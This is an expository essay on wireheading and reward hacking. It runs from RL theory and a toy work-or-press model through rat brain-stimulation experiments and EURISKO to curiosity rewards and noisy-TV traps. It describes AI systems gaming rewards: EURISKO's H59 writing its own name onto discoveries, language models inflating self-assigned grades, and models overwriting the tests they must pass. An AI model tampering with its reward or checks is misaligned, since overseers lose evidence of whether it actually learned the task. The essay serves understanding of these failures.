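# Wireheading and the difference between scoring well and understanding

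## What a reward signal does and how it can part from the goal

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by giving it a numerical score, the reward signal, for how well it has done, and making the behaviour that led to high scores more common. Designers choose the reward to measure something they want, such as a won game or a clean floor. Wireheading happens when the system gets a high reward by tampering with whatever produces it, for instance by covering a sensor or editing a file of scores. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted electrodes.

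The worry is partly about what such a system might do, and partly that its designers lose their main evidence that it has learned the task, which is usually a high score. Once the system can produce the score directly, a high score no longer shows that it has learned anything else, and the designers may well miss this because the score looks better than ever. The same problem now arises with language models, since part of their training comes from graders, which are tests, programs, other models or people that score their output. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier invented the standard method of training language models on human feedback, thinks better graders and fixes for known exploits will help only for the next few generations of models, according to Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026).

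### The training cycle

A reinforcement learning system repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a reward and a new observation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds an internal state, which the system updates with each observation and uses to choose its next action. The rule for choosing actions is called the policy. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers.

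Reward is a matter of the moment. The return adds up the rewards still to come, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A value function gives the return the system can expect from a given situation if it follows a given policy. A chess program that gets 1 for a win and 0 for everything else gets no reward for a strong opening, but the position it reaches has a high value. In this theory, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. The designers' intended goal affects which policy is best only through the rewards.

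The reward channel is everything that computes, carries or records the rewards: sensors, test scripts, memory, human raters. In practice it sits in the same world as the system, sometimes on the same computer, though textbook diagrams show it as outside the system's control.

Many training methods descend from a rule that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named REINFORCE. After each trial, every parameter changes by

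learning rate × (reward − baseline) × eligibility

The baseline is typically a running average of past rewards. A parameter's eligibility measures how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to that parameter would affect the probability of the action just taken. Formally, it is the derivative of the logarithm of that probability. So an action becomes more likely if it earned more than the baseline and less likely if it earned less. Williams proved that on average these changes move the parameters in a direction that raises expected reward. For tasks with many steps, the return replaces the single reward, and a learned value function often serves as the baseline, as in *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026). Methods of this kind are called policy gradient methods.

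Reward in this rule only scales a change to the parameters. The system does not need to observe the reward or represent it.

### Work or press

A system might either work or press a button that feeds directly into its reward channel. Working gives an average reward of 0.6, because the system does the task imperfectly, and pressing always gives 1. One parameter, the system's preference for pressing, sets the probability p that it presses. p is near 0 if the preference is strongly negative, 0.5 if it is zero, and near 1 if it is strongly positive.

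This is one of the simplest learners that Williams analysed. Its eligibility is 1 − p after a press and −p after work. Weighting each case by how often it occurs, and leaving out the learning rate, the average push towards pressing with a baseline b is

p × (1 − b) × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (0.6 − b) × (−p) = 0.4p(1 − p)

The baseline cancels. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives a general formula that leads to the same result. An action's preference changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Here that average is 0.6 + 0.4p, so pressing has an advantage of 0.4(1 − p).

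| Chance of pressing (p) | Average push towards pressing | Working trials per 100 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 99 | 0.604 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.996 |

The push is positive everywhere between the extremes, so with enough training the system ends up pressing. How long that takes depends heavily on how often it presses at the start. If the learning rate were 0.1 and every trial moved the preference by exactly the average amount, a system that began by pressing 10% of the time would need about 330 trials to reach 50%. Starting from 1%, it would need about 2,700, and from 0.1%, about 25,000.

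If the probability p of pressing the button is zero, training gives no push towards pressing it, however large the reward. Strictly, a learner of this type cannot reach zero, because, as *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) points out, that would take an infinitely large preference. But training uses a finite number of samples, and a very rare action may never appear in them. A common way of training language models draws a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the probability that such a group contains no success as (1 − p)^n, where p is now the success rate and n is the number of answers. With 16 answers and a 10% success rate, nearly one group in five has none. If success is replaced by pressing the button, with p = 0.01, about 85% of groups contain no press and so give no push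 towards pressing. A trained system may therefore behave well only because it never found the button during training.

At the other end, a system that presses 99 times in 100 gets almost no practice at working. The parameters that affect how well it works receive useful feedback on only one trial in a hundred. The habit is also slow to undo. If the designers raise the average reward for work to 1.2, making pressing the worse choice, the push changes direction, but at p = 0.99 its size is only 0.002.

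The problem can be worse with three or more actions, as Mei and Osband explain. Actions worse than the habitual one lower the average reward, so the habitual action looks better than average. It then gains probability at nearly full speed because it is common, while the best action gains slowly because it is rare. In their illustration, three actions gave rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy started with a 1% chance of taking the best one. The ordinary policy gradient moved towards an inferior action and took more than 7,000 iterations to escape. In bad cases, the escape time can grow exponentially.

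When the system presses the button every time, each trial gives a reward of 1, the baseline settles at 1, and the difference between them is zero. The parameters then stop changing, including those that govern the quality of the work. The same thing can happen without a button in group-based training of language models. *COPO* (2025) describes a model that has mastered its easy problems and finds no correct answers to the hard ones. The rewards within each group are equal, so training stagnates. Updates stop for the same reason whether a system has mastered everything its task can teach or has found the button and barely started on the task.

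### Reward hacking and wireheading

Pressing the button is one case of reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a stand-in unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Wireheading, or reward tampering, is reward hacking in which the system acts on the reward channel itself.

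In the best-known example of reward hacking, the agent earned all its points under the rules of the game and did not tamper with the score counter. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

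A reward for finishing would fix the boat's behavior, but a better reward would not help with a system that can write its own score. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) separate ordinary reward hacking from wireheading because they need different fixes. Ordinary reward hacking needs a reward that better captures the task, while wireheading needs a design in which the system cannot gain control of the reward.

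Some writers define wireheading more narrowly. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the word for overwriting the reward on its way into the learning algorithm. A cleaning robot, for example, might lose points for each piece of rubbish its camera detects. Under the paper's definition, breaking the camera is input tampering and rewriting the penalty rule is reward-function tampering, and neither is wireheading. The broader sense covers all three acts because each interferes with the reward channel.

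"Reward hacking" also has two meanings. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty training reward, as in the boat example, from cheating on a task that a user sets in the prompt, such as by overwriting the tests a program has to pass. A model can cheat on a user's task even if training never rewarded cheating. Overwriting the tests is wireheading when their result feeds back into training. In ordinary use after training, the model may have no reward to tamper with. Wireheading is harder to delimit when people do the scoring, because a misleading answer is an ordinary output that also distorts the rater's judgment.

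### Four questions to keep apart

Arguments about wireheading often switch between claims that need different evidence. One claim is that tampering is the best policy under the reward. Africa and Ting prove this for a simple case, and the work-or-press system fits their conditions. Pressing for ever earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, the most any policy can earn. Working once and then acting optimally earns 0.6 instead of 1 on the first step, so it earns 0.4 less in total at any discount. The proof needs a button that is always available and always gives the maximum reward. If each press subtracted 0.5 from the reward, working would be the better policy. The same question arises for reward hacking without tampering. DeepMind (2020) says the points in the boat race changed the optimal policy to going in circles.

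A real learner may not find the best policy. The factor p(1 − p) shows how it might miss a profitable button for a very long time. The presence of a button can also keep a learner from learning the task, even when abandoning the task earns less reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a small grid world to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with extra reward for relieving three artificial needs. Some agents also had such a button, an action that reset the needs directly. An episode that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75, while the best routes Metoyer checked, which used the reset once or twice and then finished the task, earned at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts. Yet agents with the reset action learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 without it, and their behaviour stayed close to random.

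A system trained with reward does not necessarily aim at reward. The work-or-press system does not do so in any interesting sense, because it consists of one number, and nothing in it stands for reward. If someone cut the wire behind the button, the system would keep pressing until further training wore down its preference for doing so. A system that chose its actions because it expected reward from them would stop as soon as it had evidence that the wire was cut. While the wire is intact, the two systems can behave identically, so we cannot distinguish them by counting presses.

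Finally, a system that inflates its reward may or may not have learned the task as well. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, to write one-sentence summaries, using the grade it gave itself as the reward. The reward climbed to about 0.95, but accuracy, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from outside. A second model, Mistral-7B, also inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the answers right. In the work-or-press case, a system that presses 99% of the time averages a reward of 0.996 if its work is worth 0.6, and 0.99 if its work is worth nothing. Telling these two systems apart requires disconnecting the button and testing the work.

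## Self-stimulating rats and self-crediting programs, 1954–1990

The work-or-press system is imaginary, but psychologists built something close to it in the 1950s. James Olds, a young researcher in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University, had planned to study a region of the midbrain that controls sleep, according to his 1956 article, excerpted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. A group at Yale had recently found an area where electrical stimulation made an animal avoid whatever had triggered it. Olds accidentally found the opposite effect.

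### Rats at the lever

Olds placed a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last burst. He then gave more bursts only in that area, and went home to announce that he had made a real discovery, one that would not disappear the next day.

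Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, joined him for the formal experiment. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, used a Skinner box, a small chamber with a lever, and wired the lever to send current through the rat's electrode when pressed. They compared how much each rat pressed the lever while the current was on and after they had switched it off. Afterwards they killed the rats and examined their brains to see where the electrodes had been. According to study notes on Coggle, 7 of the 15 rats had electrodes in a rewarding place, which was the septal area, the cingulate cortex or the mammillothalamic tract. Elsewhere the current had no effect or acted as a punishment.

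NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the rats pressed the lever about as often as rats do for natural rewards, and that Olds and Milner inferred the stimulation was rewarding in itself. Comparing lever pressing with the current on and off does not quite establish this, because a current that merely made a rat restless might also make it press more often. Restlessness less easily explains the first rat's return to one particular spot.

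Later work found effective sites across much of the brain. In one early survey of 76 electrode positions, stimulation affected motivation at 47. Rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of these and avoided the current at the other 11. Some rats also pressed much faster than the first ones. According to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, Olds reported in 1956 that some kept going for 24 hours without rest, at up to 5,000 presses an hour, or about one every 0.7 seconds. *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* (Bursten and Delgado, 1958) extended the finding to monkeys.

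These results were hard to reconcile with the leading theory of reward, which held that a reward works by reducing a need, as food reduces hunger. Olds, writing for a Caltech magazine, said the rats had caused at least a minor revolution in this theory, because they worked to turn a stimulus on and not only to turn discomfort off. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had invented the box, welcomed the discovery but noted "puzzling differences" from behaviour that food sustains, in a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*. Olds's figures show one difference, since a rat working for food eventually fills up and stops.

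Hunger still affected how much rats stimulated themselves, though. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) describes rats with electrodes in a part of the brain where stimulation makes them eat. Every rat that ate when stimulated there also stimulated itself at a high rate, and depriving the rats of food often made that rate much higher. If the current had simply satisfied hunger, it should not have made them eat.

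In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats access to two levers for a limited time each day, one for food and one for brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the session on stimulation that they starved. The outcome depended on where the electrode was and on the schedule, since a rat that could eat only during a short session lost feeding time with every minute it spent at the other lever. The experiment shows that rats could choose stimulation over food even when they badly needed food, but not that any rat with such a lever would starve whatever the conditions.

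### What the patients felt

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, put electrodes in patients' brains and let some of them control the current. Because people can report what they feel, these cases might have settled whether self-stimulation brought pleasure. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath described two such patients and concluded that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

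The most famous case came later, a 24-year-old man known as patient B-19. Heath was treating him for depression and trying to change his sexual orientation. B-19 pressed his button some 1,500 times in one three-hour session, or about once every seven seconds, and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath reported that B-19 felt "pleasure, alertness, and warmth", according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. In the BBC's *The science of addiction*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge says instead that the current made B-19 intensely sexually aroused. When Heath asked about the sensation, he noticed that B-19 described it with much less enthusiasm than his pressing suggested.

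The case of B-19 supports few further conclusions, because he was one man with a drug problem, and the psychiatrist who wanted the treatment to work also recorded what he said. But the press counts clearly cannot substitute for a report of pleasure.

Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson (1998) proposed an explanation for this gap. They separated "wanting", the process that makes an animal pursue a reward, from "liking", its reaction of pleasure on getting one. They used quotation marks because either process can occur without a conscious feeling. Choices and lever presses measure "wanting". Berridge and Robinson measured "liking" by facial reactions, because rats, like human infants, make one set of mouth movements to sweet tastes and another to bitter ones. They tested rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain areas most associated with reward. The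 rats no longer sought food and would have starved if nobody had fed them, yet their faces reacted normally to sweet and bitter tastes.

"Wanting" can disappear while "liking" survives, and it might also run high without "liking", which is how Berridge and Robinson explain addiction. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes how drugs can make the "wanting" system permanently more sensitive, so that a person compulsively wants a drug for months or years. According to *Pleasure systems in the brain*, a large, widely distributed system generates "wanting", a smaller set of hot spots generates "liking", and the classic pleasure electrodes may not have generated pleasure.

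The press counts establish that stimulation took control of the rats' behaviour, but the popular picture of a rat dying in bliss goes beyond the evidence. A rat pressing 5,000 times an hour may be more like someone who cannot stop scratching. The rats may still have felt pleasure, and the current may well have had different effects at different sites.

### From the rat to the machine

Larry Niven's science-fiction murder mystery *Death by Ecstasy*, first published in 1969, is set in 2123, when people can buy a device that sends current to the brain's pleasure centre. The manager of an apartment building lets himself into the home of a tenant, Owen Jennison, whom nobody has seen for weeks, and finds him starved to death with the current on. In later fiction, Niven called people with this addiction wireheads, and writers on artificial intelligence adopted the word for machines that act directly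 on their own reward.

The analogy is fair up to a point. The rats learned something real but narrow, such as where in a field the current had come or which lever produced it, and they responded when it stopped. In both a rat with an electrode and the work-or-press system, a signal that would normally follow success reaches the learning machinery without it, and the behaviour just before the signal becomes more common. That behaviour then takes up time the learner would have spent on something else. In the starvation experiment, the loss showed up in body weight, which the experimenters could measure separately from the pressing.

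The analogy is weaker for the signal's effects. In the policy-gradient update, reward is a single number. An electrode stimulates brain tissue, some of which also controls eating, and it can trigger "wanting", learning and perhaps pleasure in proportions that vary from site to site. The rat experiments don't imply that a program that sets its own reward to 1 would crave or feel anything.

Experimenters drilled the rat's skull, placed the electrode and connected it to the lever, so the rat only had to discover what the lever did. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how a learner may behave once it has direct access to its reward, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a learner would create that access for itself.

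### EURISKO's self-crediting rule

One of the first programs known to have done so was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat began developing in 1976 and ran at Stanford University. It worked by heuristics, or rules of thumb, and its main purpose was to discover new ones. A program like this has to decide which of its many parts deserve credit when something goes well. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had met this problem in the early 1950s with a learning machine called the Snarc. It had forty simple agents with more or less random connections, and after each success a reward strengthened the connections it had just used. In a complicated maze, the same agent might suggest a good direction at one moment and a bad one at the next. The reward strengthened both suggestions, so they tended to cancel out.

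EURISKO kept much more detailed records. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored every concept as a unit with labelled slots. A slot called Worth held a number from 0 to 1,000, and another named the unit's creator. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the creator slots all contained Lenat's name at first, but as the program ran, more and more of them named the heuristic that had produced the concept. Heuristics were also units with their own Worths, and other things being equal, EURISKO gave priority to those with higher Worth.

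EURISKO's Worth numbers ordinarily followed results. The program spent weeks designing fleets of spaceships for a war game called Traveller, in which one available weapon was an energy gun. Many simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns. Ships that relied on energy guns kept losing, so the gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100.

Then a heuristic called H59, one of the first that EURISKO had produced itself, rose to a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not work out what was so good about it. They watched it and found that after another part of the program made a conjecture of high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program's evaluation then gave H59 a share of the credit, which raised its Worth even though, as Johnson points out, it did nothing useful.

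This is wireheading in the broad sense, because H59 altered the records EURISKO used to compute its score. A better definition of a valuable conjecture would not have helped, since the conjectures H59 added its name to were valuable.

Nothing in either account suggests that H59 had any aim, though Johnson says the heuristic had, in effect, learned to cheat. EURISKO generated many variations on its rules and kept the ones that scored well. If a variation happened to write its own name in the right slot, EURISKO would keep it, whether or not anything in the program represented the score as a goal.

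The fault was hard to fix because EURISKO's heuristics had full access to its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This is an early example of the kind of remedy that Africa and Ting call for against wireheading. How well it worked is less clear, because Lenat gives the episode only a paragraph and reports no test of whether later heuristics found a way around it. Full access caused at least one other strange fault, when an ill-advised experiment produced a heuristic for eliminating every heuristic that the machine had made. By luck, EURISKO eliminated that heuristic early on by applying it to itself.

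The program could catch a bad rule when its records were sound. It once tried to generalise a useful heuristic by changing an "and" in its conditions to "or". The new version registered as potentially relevant far more often, but further checks showed that it was truly relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote new rules against making that kind of change. EURISKO caught the bad rule because it measured potential and true relevance separately, but it had no such second check for H59.

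EURISKO also relied on loopholes when it won the American Traveller championship in 1981, with a fleet that human players had jeered at. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat freely admitted that such discoveries had little to do with real naval design, but he did not count this as a failure because the goal was to win the tournament. If the goal had been to learn about naval warfare, the same victory would have been reward hacking, like the boat that circled for points.

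The following year, the organisers changed the rules, making many of EURISKO's best designs illegal or useless. But Lenat reports that most of its general heuristics about the game still held, and EURISKO used them to produce a new fleet. This one was fast and unarmoured, unlike the slow, heavily armoured fleet before it, and it won again. Lenat also weeded out mistakes by hand, and he credited about 60% of the first victory to himself and 40% to EURISKO. Even so, a program that had learned only the old loopholes could hardly have coped with the new rules.

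### Minsky's argument

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky argued that our pleasure systems help us learn partly because we get bored with repeating an activity, even one that was pleasant at first. He thought every learning machine must have some protection of this sort, or it could end up repeating one activity endlessly. But a person who could control their pleasure systems at will could feel successful without having achieved anything, and Minsky thought that would be the end of everything.

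Minsky suspected that we know so little about our own minds partly because self-knowledge might let us wreck ourselves. He took people's attraction to drugs as a sign of how ready we are to try. The parts of the mind we might most want to alter, including the ideals we form in infancy, are also especially hard to change, which he thought was fortunate. If an ordinary change of mind turns out badly, a person can reverse it because their ideals are still there to judge the result, but if they change the ideals themselves, nothing is left to make them change back.

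This was an argument about how minds must be built, and Minsky offered no experiment for it. The part about boredom fits the rats reasonably well, since electrical stimulation seems to have bypassed whatever normally makes an animal stop. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that the relation between wanting and liking is not simple at all, and that liking serves to shut off alternatives. On that view, a rat that ignores its food is doing what any animal with a strong preference would do, and we need not suppose that it is blissful.

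In the work-or-press system, boredom would act like the penalty on each press that made working the better policy. It is weaker protection than it may look, because a mind that could control its pleasure system could perhaps control its boredom too. Lenat had the same difficulty with safeguards that his heuristics could edit. Minsky and Lenat both ended up relying on machinery that the learner could not change. But a system that cannot change part of itself cannot improve that part either, and Minsky accepted that a mind trying to change itself could benefit from knowing how it worked. EURISKO probably lost little from this restriction. Lenat had originally hoped that the program would improve its own control code, but every attempt had produced bugs.

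## Rewards for curiosity and satisfaction, 1991–2026

Minsky thought a learning machine needed boredom to keep it from repeating one activity forever. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, built a kind of boredom into the reward. The system earned reward for learning about its surroundings, so an activity stopped producing reward once the system had nothing left to learn from it. This looks like a way to prevent wireheading, because a system rewarded only for learning should not be able to score well without learning.

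Researchers call such a reward intrinsic, because the system computes it from its own state, such as its surprise or its unmet needs, and not from success at a task. Designers mostly turn to intrinsic rewards when the task pays rarely. A robot that gets a reward only at the exit of a maze may wander for a very long time before it gets one, and until then training has almost nothing to work with. The usual remedy is to add the two kinds of reward together, with a weight β on the second:

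total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

### From error to improvement

Schmidhuber's system had a controller, which chose actions, and a world model, which predicted what would happen next. In the first version, from 1990, the controller's reward was proportional to the world model's error. This was supposed to produce boredom automatically. The controller would seek out situations that the model predicted badly, the model would train on them and improve, and the reward would shrink, leading the controller to try other situations.

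As Schmidhuber explained the following year, this fails if part of the environment is random. The model never gets better at predicting that part, so the error stays high and the controller keeps going back. A regularity that is too hard for the model has the same effect. The new version therefore paid for improvement. A third component learned to estimate how large the model's error would be in a given situation, and the reward was the change in this estimate after each new observation:

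reward = estimated error before the update − estimated error after it

The controller's goal was to maximise the expected discounted sum of these changes, counting the negative ones too.

Schmidhuber tested this in an artificial world with 100 states, which reacted to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. With the new reward, the world model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. This is good evidence of learning because the error measures the predictions directly, independently of the curiosity reward. But random exploration is a weak baseline, and the experiment did not compare the new reward with the old one.

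Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restated the idea in terms of data compression. Newton's law of gravity fits into a short piece of code, and with its help a program can store a great many observations of falling objects in far fewer bits. A learner makes progress when it finds a shorter way to encode everything it has seen so far. Write h for that whole history, p_old and p_new for the learner's compression program before and after an update, and C for the number of bits a program needs:

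reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

If the old program needed a million bits to encode the history and the new one needs 990,000, the reward is 10,000. Schmidhuber points out that both programs have to encode the same history. Otherwise an agent could appear to improve by switching from difficult data to easy data.

### Three channels

Suppose an agent can watch three television channels. The first is a blank screen, which its model predicts perfectly. The second shows random static, which the model always gets completely wrong, for an error of 1. The third shows a pattern that the model learns over six viewings. The table gives the total reward from watching each channel six times under three rules.

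| Channel | Error at each viewing | Reward for low error (1 − error) | Reward for high error | Reward for a drop in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random static | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Learnable pattern | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

An agent rewarded for low error does best watching the blank screen, and one rewarded for high error does best watching the static, though neither learns anything by doing so. Only an agent rewarded for reducing its error does best watching the pattern, where it receives a reward of 0.2 for each of five improvements. After that, all three channels give it zero reward, so it has no reason to keep watching any of them.

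The pattern's total of 1.0 is its first error minus its last, because the errors in between cancel. Further watching cannot raise it. On the first viewing, the pattern and the static both have an error of 1, so the agent has to try each more than once and then learn where improvement is likely.

What counts as static also depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to any simple statistical method, as Schmidhuber notes, but a short program can compute all of them. A learner that cannot find such a program would get no progress reward from π. So a reward of zero may mean either that there is nothing to learn or that this learner cannot learn what is there.

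### The dark room

The blank screen is a small version of an objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, an influential theory of the brain which holds that living things act to keep surprise low. Surprise here means −log P, where P is the probability that the organism's model gave to what it sensed. In base 2, an event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of about 10 bits. The objection is that animals explore and play, even though they could avoid surprise by staying in a dark, quiet room.

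Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discussed this objection as a conversation. Friston replied that the objection rests on confusing two quantities. H(s) measures how varied the sensations are, and it is certainly low in a dark room. H(s|m) is the average surprise of those sensations to an agent with a particular model m. An animal that evolved to expect a rich and changing world would find a dark room very surprising and leave as soon as it could. Some species evolved to live in caves, and they would not find the dark surprising.

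Thornton worried that this makes the principle true by definition, because whatever an animal does, we can say it had a model that expected it to do that. Friston accepted the tautology and compared it to the one in natural selection, where the fit survive and we call them fit because they survive. Clark mostly sided with Friston but thought the principle fitted so many possible creatures that it might explain rather little about any particular one.

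The reply creates a problem for machines. An ordinary learning model would soon predict the blank screen perfectly, so an expectation of variety would keep an agent away from it only if experience could not change that expectation. The designers would have to fix it in advance, much as Minsky and Lenat fixed the parts of a mind that the learner must not change. The fixed expectation would then largely serve as a goal, and minimising surprise would explain little about why the agent left the room.

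In 2020 the psychologists Sun and Firestone raised the problem again, arguing that the standard replies risked making the theory untestable. Seth, Millidge and colleagues answered in *Curious Inferences* that an agent trying to avoid surprise over the long run has to explore now, even if exploring brings some surprise. In their mathematics, this exploration comes from a term for expected information gain, which measures how far an observation would shift the agent's beliefs. They said such models make testable predictions, for example about eye movements. They also granted that the approach might not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry, and that the free-energy principle itself is a framework, not a testable hypothesis.

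Information gain is close to learning progress, so the better answer to the dark room is close to the third rule in the table. Schmidhuber used a version of information gain as a reward in 1995, and theorists have also made it the entire goal of an idealised "knowledge-seeking agent". A television showing white noise, which *Novelty or Surprise?* calls the usual example, shows how information gain differs from surprise. Every new frame is highly improbable, but after a while none of them changes what the viewer believes.

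### The noisy television

Researchers kept using prediction error as a reward despite the 1991 warning, partly because it is simple to compute and often works. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, with curiosity as the only reward. One network turned each screen into a list of features, a second network predicted the next list, and the reward was the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one.

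One version of the curious agent scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and an agent in Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. Breaking bricks leaves more complicated patterns, which are harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. The curious agent therefore kept playing and collected points as a by-product. The researchers recorded the game scores but never used them in training, so the scores were independent evidence that the agents had learned to play.

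Burda and colleagues suspected that this worked because game designers lay out games to lead players from one new thing to the next. In some games, though, the curious agent did worse than a random one.

None of the games trapped the agents with randomness, so the researchers built a test that could. They put a reward in the last room of a nine-room maze. Agents with just this reward never found it, but agents that also had curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. Then the researchers added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal after a long time. The researchers wrote that an agent that controls a source of randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress".

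The remote control works much like the button in the work-or-press system. Using it is reward hacking but can hardly be called wireheading, because the agent doesn't change how the reward is calculated and only feeds worthless input into the calculation.

Researchers have tried several other fixes. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) identifies rewarding a fall in prediction error as the first proposed solution. According to *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a reward for novelty can get an agent past a television that flips between a few preset images, but a television with an endless supply of new images could keep the agent watching forever. The same paper describes a reward based on the change in prediction error from one moment to the next. The agent then receives a reward for turning towards the television and a penalty of about the same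 size for looking away, so it gains nothing by going back and forth.

### Farming learning progress

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested a modern version of the learning-progress reward. One network predicts the next observation. A second network estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update, and the reward is

estimated log error before the update − actual log error after it

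The method uses a second network because single errors on noisy data fluctuate, so comparing two of them could make the model appear to have got worse when it had improved. In noisy versions of an image task, a 3D maze and several Atari games, the agents did better than those with earlier curiosity rewards. They explored more of the maze and earned more of the games' own reward.

Hou and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of that gain. They gave no upper bound, so a large reward need not mean that the agent has learned a lot. Because of the logarithm, halving an error also brings the same reward whether the error was large or already tiny. An agent could in principle keep collecting reward by refining a prediction that was already good enough, until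 noise or the limits of its model stopped it.

Besides exploiting noise, an agent might try to collect progress rewards by forgetting the pattern on the third channel and learning it again. If the reward counts setbacks as well as improvements, forgetting subtracts 1.0 and relearning adds it back later, so an agent that discounts future rewards has a net loss. If the reward counts only improvements, each round adds another 1.0. Static would also produce rewards under this rule, because the agent's prediction error would fluctuate and every decrease would count as progress.

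Schmidhuber's formula requires testing both programs on the whole history, which would expose this kind of forgetting. But this takes a lot of computation as the history grows, and Schmidhuber left open when progress can be measured accurately with little computation.

An agent could also create things to learn, such as an endless series of doodles, each slightly different and easy to master. It really would learn every doodle, but its designers might have wanted it to learn something else. Schmidhuber regarded making data with new regularities as the essence of creativity, in art as well as science. He assumed that explaining the past better can only help with later tasks, and deliberately set aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. Metoyer cites 2026 work by Viteri and colleagues, who built an environment where maximising any of several curiosity rewards, including information gain,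 was an inferior way to acquire information.

Finally, progress is still a number that code computes and stores. An agent that could edit the number would not need to learn anything, just as EURISKO's H59 did not need to discover anything to get credit. Rewarding learning removes the incentive to watch static or a blank screen, but not the incentive to edit the number.

### A satisfaction reward with a cap

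Agents could tamper with an intrinsic reward directly in Metoyer's grid-world experiment, published in November 2026. The reward was for relieving needs and not for learning, but its arithmetic resembles that of the third channel. Each agent had three needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. Every need started at 0.5, grew a little at each step and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The agent's drive, D, was the sum of the squares of its needs, and its reward at each step was the fall in drive. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

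(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and drive cannot go below zero, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from this source. Discounting does not raise the limit. Some researchers had hoped that such capped rewards would be safer, since an agent has little to gain by pursuing them to extremes.

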